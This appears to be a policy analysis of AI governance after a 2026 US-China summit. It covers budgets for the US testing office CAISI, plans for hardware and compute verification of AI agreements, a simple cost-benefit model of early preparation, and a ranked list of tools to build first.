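Several observers predicted that the September summit would achieve little. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues at the Center for European Policy Analysis expected little agreement in *AI Safety* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more ambivalent, and its full headline also warned against counting the two leaders out. Campbell's forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) was the closest to the eventual result. Campbell thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw a chance of narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

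David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to the proposals themselves and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes an industry getting rules that serve its own interests, for example by imposing costs that new competitors can't afford. The concern has some basis, since Anthropic employees supplied almost half of the letter's first-day signatures and OpenAI helped with its wording. But Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which weakens the accusation. Sacks's objection is a good reason to have people outside the companies design the tools and set the thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no tools.

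Chinese officials had a similar suspicion. In a post that many analysts read as a signal of Beijing's terms, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the US to separate genuine security threats from commercial competition and to provide proof, including third-party audits, that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress considers the state investigations and the Illinois law to have mostly met the demand for proof, but that is too generous because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028 and the federal rules were secret. Still, if the post reflected Beijing's real terms, stronger domestic rules in the US might make an international deal easier.

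### Missing tools or missing will?

Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that the US can't stop because China won't. A reliable way to check that China had stopped would remove part of that problem, which suggests that better tools could have mattered. Amodei's waiting period faces the same difficulty. The MIRI treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Two or three waits of 60 to 90 days would use up a six-month lead. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that China had spent 2026 closing the gap.

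But leaders also passed over measures that required no new technology. The White House could have made the accord's audits a condition of federal contracts or asked Congress to require them. The two governments could have agreed on what counts as an incident. They could have promised money for verification research, which would not have committed either of them to slow down. Leaders announced none of these steps, although polls and the companies' own chief executives gave them political cover.

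After the September summit, Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails because, he said, they might threaten American leadership in AI. Verification can't resolve that objection, since a president who expects to win the race may prefer it to a joint slowdown even if cheating could be detected instantly. Better verification tools would matter only if that preference changed, perhaps because the danger seemed greater or the American lead less secure.

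In 2026, political will for a general slowdown was probably scarcer than the tools for one. But the US government did restrict American companies' most capable models when it saw a threat to cybersecurity, using a power it already had. Narrower decisions like this, in which officials wanted to act and used whatever was available, provide the strongest support for early preparation.

The incident channel is the best remaining test of whether a shortage of tools is holding governments back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would take weeks to write down which incidents count, who answers the line and how soon a warning must arrive, and neither country would have to slow its AI development. If the channel still lacks those rules well into 2027, a shortage of tools is unlikely to be the reason.

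## What to build first, what it costs and the case against

Writing rules for the US-China incident channel would take little more than officials' time. Most other governance tools need specialist staff or expensive hardware, and the few people who know how to build them can't pursue every idea at once.

### What expert staff cost

CAISI, the US government's main office for testing frontier models, had an operating budget of about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to IFP. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A smaller version, with basic tests and little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The White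 House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but prepared the request before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed how much better AI had become at cyberattacks.

Most of the $84 million is for people. IFP proposed a staff of 184 at a full cost of about $350,000 each, which comes to $64 million. Adding 10% for overhead gives $71 million, and adding another 18% for contracts, grants and computing gives $84 million. Only about $6 million is for computing, so the budget would not cover a large laboratory to test verification hardware.

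IFP also calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave CAISI the same share of government spending that Britain gives its AI Security Institute. That figure is a poor target, because the two offices test many of the same models and the work does not grow with the size of the government. Comparing the budgets directly is more informative, and Winter and Bullock report that the British institute receives roughly ten times as much money as CAISI, although the US has the larger AI industry.

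A bigger budget may not fill the posts. Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of building government capacity. They say the US and the European Union both struggle to hire because private companies can pay many times a government salary. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. That would be cheaper than permanent staff, but some of them would work for the companies at the centre of the emergency.

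### What the hardware costs

A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, according to IFP. A good cluster for developing verification prototypes might cost tens of millions.

IFP does not put a price on a complete data centre that outsiders could verify. The nearest figures are RAND's, for a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from the most capable spies. RAND estimated that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million. But RAND thought engineers could build its design with existing technology, whereas a verifiable data centre still needs research. Security and verifiability also conflict to some extent, because equipment that lets outsiders check a data centre can give attackers another way in.

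In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. That is roughly what Vela spent on seismology in a single year in the 1960s, before adjusting for inflation. Milton counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. IFP's figure of barely 50 people may include part-time and non-engineering work. Milton runs Amodo, which would benefit from new government funding, and acknowledges this interest. IFP also thanked Milton for comments on its report, so the two counts may not be independent.

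| Item | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million | IFP, 2026 |
| CAISI, request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | IFP, 2026 |
| CAISI, fully equipped | At least $84 million a year | IFP, 2026 |
| One rack of AI chips | Over $3 million | IFP, 2026 |
| Prototyping cluster | Tens of millions of dollars | IFP, 2026 |
| Secure data centre, proof of concept | $37–50 million | RAND, cited by IFP, 2026 |
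| Secure data centre, full scale | $277–345 million | RAND, cited by IFP, 2026 |
| All verification research so far | Under £15 million | Milton, 2026 |
| Proposed British verification project | £10 million | Milton, 2026 |

Employing all 50 people in the field for a year at $350,000 each would cost $17.5 million, less than the price of six racks. For the next year or two, the shortage of people who can do the work will probably matter more than the cost of paying them.

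### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP has the most detailed American spending plan. It starts with an AI Verification Consortium, because no organisation is responsible for having verification tools ready if governments need them soon. CAISI and industry would lead the consortium jointly. The consortium would decide what governments should be able to verify and by when, then give grants to technical teams.

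It would also set up shared test clusters, partly with hardware donated by AI and cloud companies. Researchers could tamper with prototypes there and try to break them, which a company would be unlikely to allow in a data centre that serves paying customers.

Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising disguised training from power readings. IFP cites ZPrize, industry-funded competitions that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times, and one category improved 150-fold. Language models would need a larger improvement, because even after a 150-fold gain, the system that Karvonen and colleagues cited would take about ten hours to prove a 2,000-token answer.

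A larger competition would test whole systems. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for up to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and would make mock agreements with the other teams. One agreement might allow inference but not pre-training. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Expert judges would also look for attacks that no contestant would carry out, such as blackmailing an employee. IFP accepts that even this competition would be a much weaker test than an attack by a major intelligence agency.

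The consortium would then coordinate a pilot data centre combining the best components, to test whether they work together at a reasonable cost. Separately, DARPA would pay for complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for basic research. IFP says the basic research needs no new money from Congress, because the NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme for independent research organisations. Verification would have to compete with other fields for the X-Labs money.

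The plan sensibly tests cheap components before paying for a data centre, but an American consortium might produce tools that China would not trust. IFP concedes that US government involvement could reduce foreign confidence, but judges that speed probably matters more. Shih and colleagues would put joint research first. IFP does recommend using the US-China dialogue to discuss which technologies each side would accept. Holding that discussion before the consortium chooses its designs would take little time and could avoid a second round of development.

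Another problem is that companies would help design the equipment that might later restrict them. Amodo calls for a red team that controls the test plan and publishes everything it finds, including failures. The consortium would need a similar team, with funding that the companies could not withdraw.

### Who is paying now

Few current programmes pay specifically for treaty verification. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funds research on trustworthy AI, with one tier of grants up to $1 million and another of $1–5 million or more, according to Oregon State University's *2026 science of trustworthy ai grant*. The programme covers AI safety in general, including how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, and a verification project would have to fit those aims.

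The word "verification" can also mislead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a British government programme on "formal verification", which means proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended. This could help engineers write safer code for a monitoring device, but it would not show whether a rival was hiding a data centre.

At the smallest scale, a researcher sought money in 2026 for *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a Manifund project to develop more efficient zero-knowledge proofs of how much computing a training run had used. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in a review there that such proofs would probably never be efficient enough for frontier training, but that a proof that this is impossible would be useful. Some unpromising ideas are therefore worth funding at this stage, because a modest grant can stop a government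 from later spending millions on a method that cannot work.

Britain could move quickly. Milton wants its AI Security Institute to review Amodo's pilot, which would require no outside funding, and then to set up its own verification team and award early grants. The British government has relevant experience from around 1990, when it held practice weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets. Milton's claim that Britain could gain "an important piece of international leverage" within weeks is much less convincing, because no government has yet agreed to use the technology.

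### A simple model of being ready

The formula p × q × V − C gives the net value of building a tool early. The first factor, p, depends on how often policy windows open and how long the tool stays usable. If windows open at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the tool lasts L years, the chance of at least one window in that time is

p = 1 − e^(−λL).

All the inputs in the following example are invented. Suppose windows open on average once every ten years, so λ is 0.1, and the tool lasts three years. Then p is about 26%. Suppose also that having the tool raises the chance of a good decision by five percentage points, so q is 0.05, and that the tool costs $200 million. The project breaks even if the better decision is worth

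$200 million / (0.26 × 0.05) ≈ $15 billion.

If the tool lasts only one year, p falls to 9.5% and the break-even value rises to $42 billion. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption in the example at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even value of a better decision |
|---|---|
| Original example | $15 billion |
| The tool lasts one year | $42 billion |
| The tool lasts ten years | $6 billion |
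| The tool also brings $100 million in everyday benefits | $8 billion |
| The tool also adds a three-point chance of an equally bad decision | $39 billion |
| The method has a one-in-four chance of working, and the full $200 million is spent at once | $62 billion |
| The same one-in-four chance, but a $20 million test comes first | $20 billion |

The last two rows show the value of funding in stages. A funder who tests first always pays $20 million, but pays the other $180 million only if the method works. This reduces the expected cost from $200 million to $65 million, assuming that the test gives a clear answer and does not delay the tool past the next window.

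Maintenance can also be a better investment than construction. If no window opens in three years and another $40 million would keep the tool usable for a fourth, that spending breaks even at about $8 billion. Funders who pay for a prototype and then let it decay give up this cheaper option.

The model leaves out a lot. It ignores that some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new government's term, so a funder could time a project for them. It also ignores that the tool must be finished before its useful life can begin. And q could be close to zero if leaders would accept inspectors and a shutdown without the tool, or would reject any limit however well they could verify it.

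The result depends most on V. If a better decision were worth $1 trillion, readiness would need to raise the chance of that decision by only 0.08 percentage points to justify spending $200 million. Nobody can estimate a political effect that precisely. The model is therefore more useful for comparing tools than for deciding whether preparation in general is worthwhile. Two tools that serve the same agreement often have a similar V, so it drops out of the comparison.

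### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make the boldest case for spending early. Under what they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers may well create transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
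2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify it "a thousand times over in expectation".

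The proposals are much more modest than this language suggests. Winter and Bullock want reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, better testing, secure model weights and easier hiring. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They do not propose verification hardware, and they think a treaty banning frontier AI development is a bad idea. Amodo has nevertheless borrowed the phrase "radical optionality" for its own goal of having several verification schemes available.

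The fourth assumption is only partly right. Hiring and technical research take years, but Congress has written emergency powers in a week, and inspectors could count chips within months. The argument therefore supports early spending on hiring and research more than on drafting laws.

The 95% argument is weaker than it looks. For a 5% chance of success to repay the cost a thousand times over, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $4 trillion for a $200 million tool. Preventing a global catastrophe could be worth that much, but Winter and Bullock require only "some positive impact" for success, which might be a slightly better report to a regulator.

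If the stakes are high enough, the argument also justifies almost any project with a 5% chance of helping, including two projects that would undermine each other. Winter and Bullock themselves notice this problem in the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should restrict a technology until its makers can show it is safe. They object that a restriction intended to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. A new surveillance power or a shutdown mechanism might do the same, and a small chance of enormous harm can cancel out a small chance of enormous benefit.

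They partly avoid the difficulty by supporting only measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and by counting damage to innovation as a harm. They also leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they argue officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But these limits mean the spending is no longer almost unlimited.

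Scarce expertise is another limit. The field has about 15 full-time engineers, and one who spends a year on a secure chip can't spend that year on recomputation. A government could offer to pay for both projects and still have staff for only one. The argument for radical optionality therefore works best against objections based only on price. It doesn't help decide which of two affordable tools the available engineers should build.

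### Obsolescence and lock-in

AI research moves quickly, which is a reason to prepare early but also makes preparations go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered the model.

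For laws, Winter and Bullock's answer is to let an agency define which models a rule covers, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. This gives unelected officials more power, so Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's authority and have elected officials oversee it. For hardware, funders can pay for test methods, skilled staff and designs that work under several rules. A team that has broken five monitoring devices, and the cluster it used, will still be useful for testing a sixth, while a current probe tuned to one chip may not work on its successor.

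Building early can also lock in a poor standard. Once data centres have installed a device and a regulator has written rules around it, replacing it means new equipment and new negotiations. IFP's consortium would increase this risk by having the main companies agree on one complete reference design. Amodo would prefer many teams to build their own, but that is hard with 15 engineers, because four competing teams would have fewer than four each. As a compromise, teams could share test clusters and compete on components, and governments could wait to require any device until an independent red team has tried to defeat it.

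### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that can check what every large data centre is doing would be useful to a government that wanted to spy on or control companies. Milton tells British ministers that verification devices might end up in every AI data centre in the world and make their suppliers very valuable. Anyone worried about surveillance could cite the same forecast as a reason to oppose the devices. The phone-records programme that grew out of the PATRIOT Act shows that promises about how officials will use a tool are not enough.

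Technical design can reduce the danger, for example by having network taps send out only fingerprints of the data. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, describes how developers could prove that a model had passed certain safety tests without exposing sensitive information. Winter and Bullock add that some kinds of capacity protect the public without giving officials much new power over it. Being very good at testing models, for example, is unlikely to make an agency a tool of repression.

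These replies are less convincing for chips that can block work, because requiring several parties to approve each change to the rules would protect users only while those parties remained independent of one another. A reader of Bullock (2026), a short version of the radical optionality essay, raised a related concern about American agencies. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader argued that this makes it very hard to build an expert staff there. It also means a president could direct whatever powers such an agency already has.

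### False assurance

A bad verification tool may be worse than none. If leaders believe a monitor would catch any hidden training, they may accept a deal they would otherwise refuse, and then relax other precautions. A side that cheated would gain the most from this confidence. Most detection rates published so far are for single chips and known ways of disguising training, so they are a weak basis for a treaty.

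Adversarial testing is the best answer, and IFP's competition would provide more of it than the field has now. Governments could also use more than one method and require inspectors to publish how large a violation their tools could miss. But even a rule that can be verified may be the wrong one. A government might confirm that a rival had kept every training run below an agreed limit and then find that smaller runs were dangerous too. Better instruments cannot fix that mistake, which is one reason to employ people who study the models as well as people who monitor the chips.

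### Preparation as a substitute for action

Funding research is easier than restricting a powerful industry, so a government could set up a verification consortium, say it was dealing with AI risk, and put off decisions it could already make. The September 2026 summit and accord give this objection some force, since leaders passed over steps that required no new technology.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya accepts that verification alone may not persuade states to hold back, but argues that research done in advance could still be decisive. Both can be true, since a tool might make no difference under one president and be decisive under the next. But this argument makes it easy to keep funding research indefinitely without anyone having to decide anything.

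Governments can reduce this risk by saying beforehand what would make them act. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) recommended that the White House plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. IFP wants CAISI to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research, but crossing one would only lead officials to consider moving people and computing power to safer work. A firmer version would name the official who has to decide and set a deadline for a public answer, while still leaving elected leaders free to say no.

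### Making a slowdown more likely

People who think any slowdown would be a mistake have good reason to oppose verification tools, since even a supporter such as David (in Somerville) expects the tools to make a treaty more likely. A similar worry is that giving regulators a hammer may lead them to "hallucinate nails". Winter and Bullock, who discuss this worry, admit they cannot rule it out but think deliberately keeping regulators weak would be short-sighted.

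The main reply is IFP's argument that governments without precise tools will choose crude ones, and there is some evidence for it. IFP reports that fourteen US states were considering statewide moratoriums on data centres and that New York had paused permits for the largest new ones. Most of these proposals respond to local concerns such as electricity prices, so they are weak evidence about how governments would react to a dangerous model. But they show that politicians will propose stopping construction altogether when they have nothing more selective to offer.

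Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would happen without the tools. Better verification protects AI companies if they would otherwise be shut down completely, but it exposes them to restrictions if they would otherwise face none. Supporters of early building should admit this, because opponents will notice it anyway. Supporters can still reasonably argue that voters and legislators should be able to choose a limited slowdown, and that a lack of equipment is a poor reason to rule one out.

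### Which tools to build first

The ranking below is for a funder who does not know when a policy window will open or which agreement governments will want. The lead times and costs are rough judgements where researchers have published no figure.

| Rank and tool | Lead time | Cost | Use without a treaty | Shelf life | Potential for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert government staff | 1 to 3 years | Up to $84 million a year for CAISI | High | Long, if staff keep working on current models | Low to moderate |
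| 2. Incident rules, contacts and exercises | Weeks to months | Mostly staff time | High | About a year between updates | Low |
| 3. Test clusters and independent red teams | 1 to 2 years | Tens of millions of dollars | Moderate | A few years | Low |
| 4. Chip registers and searches for hidden sites | Under 1 year for registers | No published estimate | High | Long, but less useful as training needs fewer chips | Moderate |
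| 5. Short, modular draft agreements | Months | Mostly staff time | Low | 1 to 2 years | Low |
| 6. Recomputation checks for inference | 1 to 3 years | Tens of millions of dollars for pilots | Moderate | Several years | Moderate |
| 7. A complete verifiable data centre | Several years | Perhaps $40 million to $350 million | Moderate | One or two generations of chips | Moderate |
| 8. Chips that enforce rules | 2 to 5 years or more | Probably the highest | Moderate | Long, but faults are hard to fix | High |
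| 9. Broad emergency powers over AI | Weeks | Little money | High | Until repeal or expiry | High |

Expert staff come first because every other tool depends on them and governments cannot hire them quickly in a crisis. They would be useful even without a treaty, since they test new models and advise other agencies on cyberattacks and biological risks. This work also keeps their skills current, which never happened at the American reserve vaccine factories.

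Incident rules are worth writing before a crisis, even though officials could write them quickly during one, because they cost almost nothing and only practice will reveal their faults. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with companies and outside experts, a formal review after each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about incident response. Short draft agreements cost just as little but rank lower, because they have little use until governments want to sign something and outsiders may write a text that leaders won't accept.

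Test clusters rank above any particular device because, according to the model, an early test can prevent a much larger mistake. Chip registers can immediately help enforce export controls, and every method of checking known chips depends on finding the hidden ones. But the registers also give a government a detailed map of private computing power, so they need legal limits on who can see the data.

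Recomputation for inference should come before recomputation for training. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends this order, with audits of finished models used until training checks are ready. Researchers have already tested ways to match inference results, and ordinary customers could use the same checks to confirm that they are getting the model they paid for. That gives companies a reason to maintain the technology between policy windows.

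Building the data centre can wait until its components have survived serious attacks, but parts of it could start as ordinary security measures. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining existing chip features with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, chips already on sale allow limited verification for work that is not very sensitive. A pilot with customers who do such work would test the engineering before any government had to trust it with secrets.

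Rule-enforcing chips rank near the bottom because a design fault or a captured update system could do lasting harm across millions of chips. They have the longest lead time, which would normally be a reason to start early, so design research and open review are still worth funding now, but large-scale manufacture is not. Broad emergency powers come last because legislators can write them quickly and a government could abuse them from the first day. Narrow powers to demand information about serious incidents are much safer and belong with the incident rules.

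The first items on the list are affordable. Raising CAISI's budget from the requested $27 million to $84 million would add $57 million. A $30 million test cluster and $4 million in prizes would bring the first-year total to about $91 million, less than half the cost of the invented tool in the model.

The order depends on what the funder believes. A funder who expected serious US-China negotiations within two years should move recomputation and draft agreements earlier, because both would be needed immediately. One who thought such a deal impossible should spend almost everything on staff, incident reporting and the security of American data centres. One who mainly feared an abusive government should move chip registers later and insist on outside oversight of CAISI before expanding it.
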